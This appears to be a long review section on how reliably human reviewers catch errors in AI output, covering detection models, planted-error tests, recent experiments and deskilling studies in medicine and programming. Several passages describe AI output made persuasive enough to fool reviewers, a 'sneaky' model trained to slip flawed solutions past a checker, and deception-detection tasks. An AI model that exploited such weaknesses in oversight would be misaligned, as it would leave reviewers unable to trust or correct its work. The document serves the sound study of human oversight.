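Rare errors can make reviewers more reluctant to flag items, which leaves d′ unchanged, whereas complacency can lead them to skip items, which lowers it. If a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct items starts approving half of all items without reading them, the rates fall to 40% and 10%, and d′ drops from 1.68 to 1.03. The reviewer then appears worse at telling good work from bad, even though their judgement of the items they read is unchanged. To check whether a drop in d′ reflects a loss of skill, a laboratory could tell the same reviewers they are being tested and give them enough time to read every item.

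### When checking less is a sensible choice

Reviewers may also check less because they have weighed the time checking takes against the errors they expect to find. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this decision. In the model, an AI makes an error in a share q of its drafts, and a reviewer who looks steadily needs κ minutes on average to find an error. The chance of having missed it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). A found error takes R minutes to repair, while a missed one takes up c minutes later.

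Checking is worthwhile as long as one more minute saves more than a minute of expected later work. It stops being worthwhile when

q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ = 1

Rearranging this gives the share of errors that the reviewer misses:

e^(−V/κ) = q† / q, where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, the reviewer should not check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%.

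| AI drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Catch rate | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |

As the AI improves, the catch rate falls sharply, but the share of faulty drafts that go out stays the same and the reviewer saves time. If the reviewer overestimates the AI, however, many more faulty drafts go out. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do will catch 15% of the errors, and 8.5% of all drafts will go out with one.

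Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. When the instructions gave the true rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, but the increase was abrupt, whereas the model predicts a gradual one. The experiment used a single AI model with the costs written into its instructions, and Lijo acknowledges that it provides no direct evidence about people. Still, a laboratory that uses AI reviewers should keep what it tells them about error rates the same from one test to the next.

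### How planting errors changes the result

Like planting threats at airports, planting errors in AI output makes errors less rare and can raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. Suppose an AI makes errors in 1% of its outputs and a laboratory plants errors in another 3%, so reviewers meet an error in about 4% of outputs. Suppose also that a reviewer has a d′ of 1.68 and always chooses the best criterion, again treating a missed error as nine times as bad as a false alarm. That reviewer would catch 28% of errors without planting and 60% with it.

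Real reviewers may adjust much less than that. If the pattern in Wolfe's 2005 experiment applied to them, a fourfold rise in error frequency would add only about 8 percentage points to the catch rate. Looking for tools in pictures is very different from reviewing AI output, so it isn't safe to correct a laboratory's results using either estimate.

Planting errors can also hide a decline in reviewers' catch rate over time. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, errors become ten times rarer for reviewers who never see planted ones. For reviewers who also see planted errors in 3% of outputs, the total falls only from about 8% to 3.5%. These reviewers have less reason to relax, so their catch rate may stay steady while that of colleagues outside the programme drops.

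CASRA argues that this side effect is a benefit in airports, because planted threats with immediate feedback keep up screeners' attention and motivation. It sells software for analysing the results, so it has an interest in the practice, and the newsletter gives no figures for the size of the benefit. But new airport officers improved after a burst of frequent threats, which supports the argument.

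The reply is convincing for a laboratory that permanently plants errors in everyone's work. Its users then always benefit from the higher catch rate, so it matters little how reviewers would do if the programme stopped. The reply is less convincing if the laboratory plants errors for only two weeks a year, or in only one team's work, and then applies the result to everybody all year. The spacecraft experiments suggest that the benefit may also be limited to the kinds of error the laboratory plants.

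Greater suspicion also leads reviewers to reject more correct outputs. The reviewer in the example would reject about 8% of correct outputs when errors are planted, compared with about 1% when they aren't. That increase may be acceptable for commands that could delete a database, but not for routine changes to documentation.

A laboratory could test whether the frequency of planted errors changes the share that reviewers catch. It could randomly assign reviewers to see planted errors in either 1% or 5% of outputs, drawing the errors from the same set and not telling reviewers which group they were in. If both groups had the same catch rate, the frequency of planting would probably matter little. If the 5% group caught a larger share, the false alarm rates would help to show why. More false alarms with no change in d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish errors from correct outputs,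 would suggest a shift in criterion, meaning that reviewers had become more willing to flag any output.

Such a comparison needs many outputs, because planted errors are scarce in the 1% group. If the true catch rates were 50% and 60%, each group would have to review about 23,000 outputs for the laboratory to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Differences between reviewers would raise that number. The laboratory could reduce it by having each reviewer work at both frequencies, but the officers' results suggest that a period with frequent errors can affect performance afterwards. Half the reviewers should therefore start at the low frequency and half at the high one, with a gap before the switch.

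The laboratory could then estimate the catch rate without planted errors. Suppose the AI makes errors in 0.5% of outputs, so the two groups face errors in about 1.5% and 5.5% of outputs, and they catch 50% and 60% of them. A straight line through these two points gives a catch rate of about 47% without planting. But in Wolfe's 2005 experiment, the miss rate rose by a similar amount for each tenfold drop in frequency, so it changed fastest when targets were very rare. If the catch rate here follows the same pattern, the estimate is about 42%. A third group with even fewer planted errors would help show which curve fits better, though it would have to review more outputs than the other two.

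## Experiments in which people check AI output

A wrong answer from a language model can be long, fluent and well argued, so a reviewer may read all of it and still miss the mistake. Several experiments published in 2025 and 2026 measured how often people catch such errors and whether help from an AI makes them better at it.

### When an AI helps with the answer

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on help of this kind, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through Prolific, on 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to overseeing AI. People had to decide, for example, whether an AI's last message in a conversation was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which claims about a country's customs were true.

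Some people worked alone and saw no AI answer. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with a short reason for each. In the third condition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could change those answers. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

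The researchers compared the groups' answers with those each model gave alone. A group caught a model's error if it answered correctly where the model was wrong, so accuracy on those questions serves as a catch rate. A wrong group answer where the model was right counts as a false alarm.

| | Accuracy on all questions | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 24% |
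| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16% |
| Working alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 11% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with either kind of help, but the catch rate fell by about 16 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 14 with Gemini's, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop. People with help agreed with the model more often, which improved their answers where it was right and worsened them where it was wrong.

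Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, stayed about the same with Gemini's help (0.41 without it and 0.45 with it), which suggests that people mainly became more willing to accept the model's answers. With Sonnet's help, d′ fell from 0.38 to 0.16, which suggests that people also became worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. These values are rough because many questions had more than two possible answers and people working alone weren't judging an AI's answer.

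In a dataset about deception, people who chose from a list of candidate answers could not see which one Sonnet preferred. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself in the questions about culture.

The loss also occurred in a task that resembles real oversight, judging whether plans for a household robot were safe. Without AI help, groups recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one set. With help from Gemini they recognised 84.9%, and with help from Sonnet 81.2%, although both models made them more accurate on safe plans.

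Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, because they cannot confirm from their records that they assigned people to conditions at random. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so the difference between the two could come from the method or the model. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. This may partly explain why accuracy on web-search questions was 26 points lower with Sonnet's help.

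Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In 800 of the questions, people had to guess which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. In one of these questions, one reply ended by asking about a movie. Both models chose the other reply because nothing else in the visible text mentioned a movie, and so did all six people who had help. The user had preferred the reply that asked about the movie, and all three people who worked alone chose it. It seems harsh to count the other six as having missed a mistake.

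### Planted errors in an AI's ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos by moving some scores at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors.

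The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors in the analysis, with a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. An error counted as caught if the expert gave an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5, and a looser cut-off would have raised both rates. The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A laboratory that planted bigger errors one year than the year before could therefore report a much higher catch rate from equally skilled reviewers.

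Experts revised their own scores 21% of the time after seeing a planted wrong score from the AI, and 17% of the time after seeing a correct one. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. But these experts had already scored the videos themselves, so any who thought the AI was wrong had good reason to keep their own score.

The experts may have found the planted errors easier to catch than many natural ones, because the researchers left out planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video or on which the experts did not clearly agree. In one video, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of the cell cycle, a natural error of the kind the researchers left out. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first rated the video, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged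 the mistake.

### The effort of correcting an AI

Having to correct errors can make reviewers report fewer of them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people were asked to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

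Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Those who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. This suggests that a reviewer pool's catch rate could change as its members' opinions of AI change. However, attitudes were not randomly assigned, so the result does not prove that making someone more sceptical would make them a better reviewer.

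The published version of *Bias in the Loop* adds that whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference. Students in the spacecraft experiments became more careful after seeing the software fail, but people can learn to be careful from a failure only if they notice it, and an early mistake in a table of emissions is easy to overlook.

In a consultant's report, *AI Output Quality Governance*, Sneider (2026) says that reviewers in this experiment caught 31% of conceptual errors, such as the use of a wrong rule, and 82% of spelling and digit errors. The abstracts of the paper's two versions give no catch rates by type of error. Sneider also places the experiment at the University of Mannheim, but the paper lists the researchers at LMU Munich and the University of Maryland. The gap between the two kinds of error is plausible, but the figures are unconfirmed.

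### Checking the work of an agent

An AI agent may visit dozens of web pages before it answers, and the user then has to decide whether to trust the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company and Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps.

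Participants in the initial study gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer.

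The researchers then tested three ways to summarise the agent's log. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But many participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, and an agent can follow reasonable steps and still read the wrong number from a page.

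For the last study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The accuracy and confidence figures in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. With so few answers, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

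The new interface cut the average time to find an error from 271 to 230 seconds, but it also made participants more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the new interface's green ticks contributed, because it showed a tick whenever the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the share of errors they catch.

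Many participants in this study repeated the task themselves in a browser. Reviewers may not check this thoroughly in their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. Some of them treat test results as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. A developer who relies only on tests will miss any error the tests do not cover, even one they could have found by reading the code.

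Other AI agents sometimes do part of the checking. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents caught many mistakes themselves, so an error the person missed did not necessarily go uncorrected. They also caught some of the person's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The record cannot include errors that neither the person nor the agents noticed, so the person's true catch rate could have been lower.

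### Errors that experts have already marked

To test reviewers, a laboratory needs outputs whose mistakes have been reliably identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long answers that experts had checked. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the medical dataset, AI models made the errors unprompted. Experts wrote the flawed solutions for the science dataset, and a model produced those in the mathematics dataset.

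With these datasets, researchers can score whether a reviewer finds the actual error or only rejects the answer. On the medical questions, a clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best AI model. Programmers did better, finding the flaw in 60% of flawed arguments about whether code worked. But when an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, they found the flaw only 26% of the time. A test in which every error leads to a wrong conclusion would not reveal this weakness.

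These human scores are rough. The medical score comes from one clinician, and a panel might have done better. An AI model decided whether each description of an error matched the experts' description, and the programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the mix of errors may differ from the mix a deceptive AI would produce.

A laboratory could use the collection to train reviewers or try out a test. It would be less suitable as a secret test, because the datasets are public and reviewers could look up the answers. Many of the errors come from models that developers have since replaced, so they may differ from the errors reviewers see now.

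### AI critics and persuasive mistakes

Researchers hoped early on that AI could help people find errors by criticising other AI output. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them (recounted in the preprint of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

In a 2024 OpenAI study, reviewers looked for deliberately inserted bugs in computer code with help from a model called CriticGPT. Shi and colleagues summarise the result as mixed, because reviewers did better with CriticGPT than without it but no better than CriticGPT alone.

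The catch rate of assisted reviewers is hard to interpret over time. Suppose a critic finds 60% of errors one year and 75% the next, and reviewers accept its findings. Their catch rate rises from 60% to 75%, even if they would find fewer errors by themselves than before. Testing reviewers both with and without the critic would reveal any decline in their own ability.

Training can also make an AI's errors harder to catch. Developers often train language models on people's ratings, and if raters approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, the training rewards whatever made it convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of training made a model's wrong answers harder for people to reject. Such training could therefore lower a catch rate even if the reviewers and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

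Other training may make AI output easier to check. The 2025 preprint also describes work by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who trained a checker model to tell correct solutions from flawed ones. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a "sneaky" one for flawed solutions that could fool the checker. The resulting explanations were easier to check than those from training for correctness alone, but the solutions were modestly less accurate.

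More recent work suggests that the kind of help people receive matters. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. In another experiment that year, Xu and colleagues found that splitting a task into smaller questions helped people check facts but failed completely when they had to detect deception. The smaller questions drew people's attention to what a conversation was about and away from whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

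### Why the results do not form a trend

Four of the 2026 papers, arranged by publication date, seem to show people rapidly getting worse at catching AI errors:

| Published | Study | Who checked | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Technology workers | Calling an agent's wrong answer wrong | 54% |
| July | Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | Disagreeing with a planted score | 44% |
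| October | Shi and colleagues | Groups of three online workers, with AI help | Answering correctly where the model was wrong | 21–22% |
| November | *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | A person working with AI agents | Detecting a specialist agent's error | 12–26% |

The decline isn't evidence of a change over time, because the studies differ in their people, tasks, errors and definitions of a catch. The October row doesn't give the figure for people working alone, which is about 37%.

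The first and third studies also contained far more errors than reviewers would normally see. Half the answers in the February study's final experiment were wrong, as were about a third of the models' answers in the October study. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so these catch rates could overstate how well the same people would do in everyday work.

Even the same people answering the same questions can have very different catch rates against different models. The data of Shi and colleagues include 240 test questions that call for a web search, of which groups working alone answered 80% correctly. The catch rates below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

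| Model | Questions the model got right | Its errors | Errors the groups caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 8% | 221 | 177 (80%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45 | 24 (53%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 26 | 10 (38%) |

The groups' answers are identical in every row. The catch rate falls because the questions that the more accurate models got wrong also tended to be hard for people. The figure for Gemini is rough because it is based on only 26 errors, but the drop from Qwen to Sonnet is much too large to be due to chance. A laboratory that tested its reviewers on each new model's errors could report a steep decline even if the reviewers had not become any worse at catching errors.

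The choice of questions also depends on the models available at the time. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which an AI model scored below 70%, because otherwise people would have had few errors to correct. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%. With a better model, the same rule would require harder questions, and people might then do worse only because the questions were harder.

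A steady catch rate can be as misleading as a falling one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4o when they compared the three summaries, and on the newer GPT-5 in their final study. Participants correctly judged 52% of GPT-4o's wrong answers across the three summaries and 54% of GPT-5's in the final study.

The two studies do not show whether GPT-5's errors were harder to catch, because they had different participants, tasks and interfaces. Participants in the earlier study could also answer that they had insufficient information, which counted as correct for some tasks, and those in the later study had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. To compare two generations of a model, researchers could have the same people check outputs from both, in mixed order and under the same conditions.

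Small differences in how researchers combine answers can also make accuracy appear to change when it hasn't. In an early version of their analysis, Shi and colleagues had about seven answers per web-search question from people working alone but only about three from people with AI help. They used the most common answer to each question, which made the larger groups more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of the AI's help. If each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. On harder questions, where each person has only a 40% chance, the larger group does worse and is right 29% of the time, compared with 35% for the group of three.

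The software that read people's answers caused another problem. On the questions about culture, it discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone because the format was unexpected, compared with 0.08% of those from people with Gemini's help. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset. The researchers could find and fix both problems because they had the individual answers. Someone comparing published percentages from two years couldn't detect either problem.

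## Field studies of whether professionals lose the skill of checking

Automation complacency can set in within about 20 minutes, and people may become careful again once they see the system fail. A loss of skill would be more serious, because a reviewer who had relied on AI for a year might give an item their full attention and still miss an error they would once have caught. The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from medicine, where some doctors have used AI on some days and worked without it on others.

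### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in November and December 2021. From then on, the centres used the system on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

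The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the earlier period and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the later one, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

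The catch rate can't be calculated from the detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. If 40% of the earlier patients had one, the doctors found adenomas in 71% of those patients. The later detection rate of 22.4% could mean that this share fell to 56%, if 40% of the later patients also had an adenoma. It could also mean that the doctors were as good as before and only 32% of the later patients had one.

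When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But the records did not give the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, and the later patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

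Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest. At one centre, it fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell more at some centres than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if detection across the four centres together had been unusually high that autumn.

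On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% they found before the centres had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors' unassisted examinations worse. However, a change in the patients could have produced the same pattern by lowering detection on all days. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that compared its reviewers with and without AI in a single month would miss a decline in both conditions.

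### Less time can look like less skill

Poland suspended its colorectal cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less, since they were no longer doing screening examinations. But if they hurried, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

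Research on patent examiners suggests that when professionals check less well, the cause may well be lack of time rather than lost skill. Examiners search earlier inventions to decide whether an application describes something new, and a promotion can reduce the hours they get for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, cites evidence that after such promotions examiners search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Examiners are unlikely to lose skill just as they are promoted, so lack of time is a much better explanation, though a promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

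A catch rate alone can't distinguish a hurried reviewer from a less skilled one. In Lijo's model, the catch rate depends on the minutes spent on each item (V) and the average minutes needed to find an error (κ):

catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

A reviewer who needs 5 minutes on average to find an error (κ = 5 minutes) and has 12 minutes per item catches 91% of errors. The catch rate falls to 80% if the employer cuts the time to 8 minutes, or if the time stays at 12 minutes but the reviewer loses skill and κ rises to 7.5 minutes. A test with a fixed 12 minutes per item would show which had happened, because the hurried reviewer would return to 91% and the less skilled one would stay at 80%.

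### Criticisms and replies

Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", because it was so large and appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. In a later reply to letters about the study, they and their colleague Yuichi Mori said it was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real. The later description fits the evidence better, because a change in patients or workload could also have affected several centres and most of the doctors at once.

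In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors' skills are changing but dispute that this must be harmful. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

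The argument is reasonable for a hospital that can rely on its AI, but weaker for people whose job is to oversee AI. Their main task is to notice when the AI is wrong, so they can't safely hand that skill over to it.

Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI help. The doctors may have been waiting for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically. This could explain how a skill fades, but the experiment doesn't show that doctors kept the habit when the AI was off.

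### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication in 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no loss of skill. The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

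| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%. A fall as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69) is just outside that range, but a fall of 4 or 5 percentage points would fit the data.

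The less experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase also took place, on average, 17 months after those in the first, so what they learned from ordinary practice could have made up for any harm from the AI. AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively, in which case they would have had little chance to become dependent on it.

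Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Polish result to when the doctors were tested. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half its examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without AI, but their unassisted detection did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve.

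The Japanese study also has a weakness. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve with practice. The study had no group that never used AI, so nobody can tell whether the doctors would have improved more without it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team concluded that the studies of lost skill differ too much in their periods, populations and methods to settle the matter. For now, the Polish result still looks like a warning, though later work has neither confirmed nor refuted it.

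### Learning to program with AI

All the Polish doctors had learned their skill before they used AI, but new reviewers may never get the chance to do so. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and explaining errors), which the researchers considered important for overseeing AI-written code.

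Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average developer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant.

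The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. The explanation is plausible, but they had not preregistered the breakdown by question type, so it needs confirmation.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how the developers used the AI. Four who left all the coding to it scored 39% on average, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code scored 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and solved their own errors scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

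The experiment measured how well participants learned Trio, which none of them already knew how to use, and they took the quiz immediately after the tasks. It therefore can't show whether an experienced programmer who uses AI for a year gets worse at finding errors in familiar code. Its results are more relevant to people who will join a reviewer pool in the next few years, if they learn their trade with AI and rarely have to find their own mistakes.

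### Pilots and manual flying

Aviation has been automated for much longer than programming. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

But flying by hand is a different skill from checking an autopilot. A pilot who has become clumsy at the controls may still notice at once that the aircraft is descending too fast. Similarly, a decline in programmers' ability to write code by hand matters for oversight only if it also makes them worse at finding errors in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin's debugging results give some reason to think that the two skills are connected, at least for beginners.

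### What each design can identify

Shen and Tamkin can attribute the difference in quiz scores to AI because they assigned AI at random. The other studies followed people doing their real jobs, but each study's results could have another explanation.

| Evidence | Comparison | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors before and after AI arrived | A change in unassisted detection | Whether AI, the patients or the workload caused it |
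| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before AI and after its removal | A change that persists without AI | Whether practice hid a loss |
| Patent examiners | Examiners before and after a promotion | The effect of a promotion that cuts their time | What else the promotion changed |
| Shen and Tamkin | Random groups with and without AI | The effect of AI on learning something new | The effect on skills people already have |

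The patent evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes people's conditions. Such an event is most informative when it changes only one thing. A laboratory might get a similar opportunity if a licensing dispute left some of its reviewers without an AI tool for several months.

### A study that could answer the question

A laboratory could find out whether AI erodes its reviewers' skill by having some reviewers start using AI later than others and repeatedly testing the same people without AI help. For people who already review AI output, the AI being studied would be a tool that helps them check, such as one that points out suspected errors. In each test, they would review AI output without that tool.

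The laboratory would first test all the reviewers and then choose at random who gets the tool now and who gets it in a year. After a year, it would test everyone again, with the same items and the same time limit for both groups. The estimated effect of the tool is the change among early starters minus the change among late starters:

effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

E and L are the unassisted catch rates of the early and late starters, and the numbers mark the first and second tests. If the early starters' rate falls from 70% to 62% and the late starters' rate falls from 70% to 67%, the estimated effect is −8 − (−3), or −5 percentage points. The 3-point fall that both groups share might come from a harder second test. Anyone who compared only the early starters' rates before and after would attribute all 8 points to the tool.

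Once the late starters have the tool too, the laboratory can check whether their scores fall in the same way. It could also take the tool away from some reviewers for a few months and retest them, as in the Norwegian study, to see whether their skill recovers. The tests would need to include correct items as well as errors, so that the laboratory can distinguish a change in skill from a change in how readily reviewers flag items.

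Such a study is feasible for a large organisation. Suppose each test contains 60 planted errors, reviewers catch about 60% of them, and the true change in catch rate varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The study would then need about 66 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and fewer than 20 per group for a 10-point effect.

Keeping the tests unassisted may be harder than finding enough reviewers. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Frequent tests could also give reviewers practice and preserve the skill that the laboratory expects to fade. Testing some reviewers only at the start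 and end would help reveal this effect.

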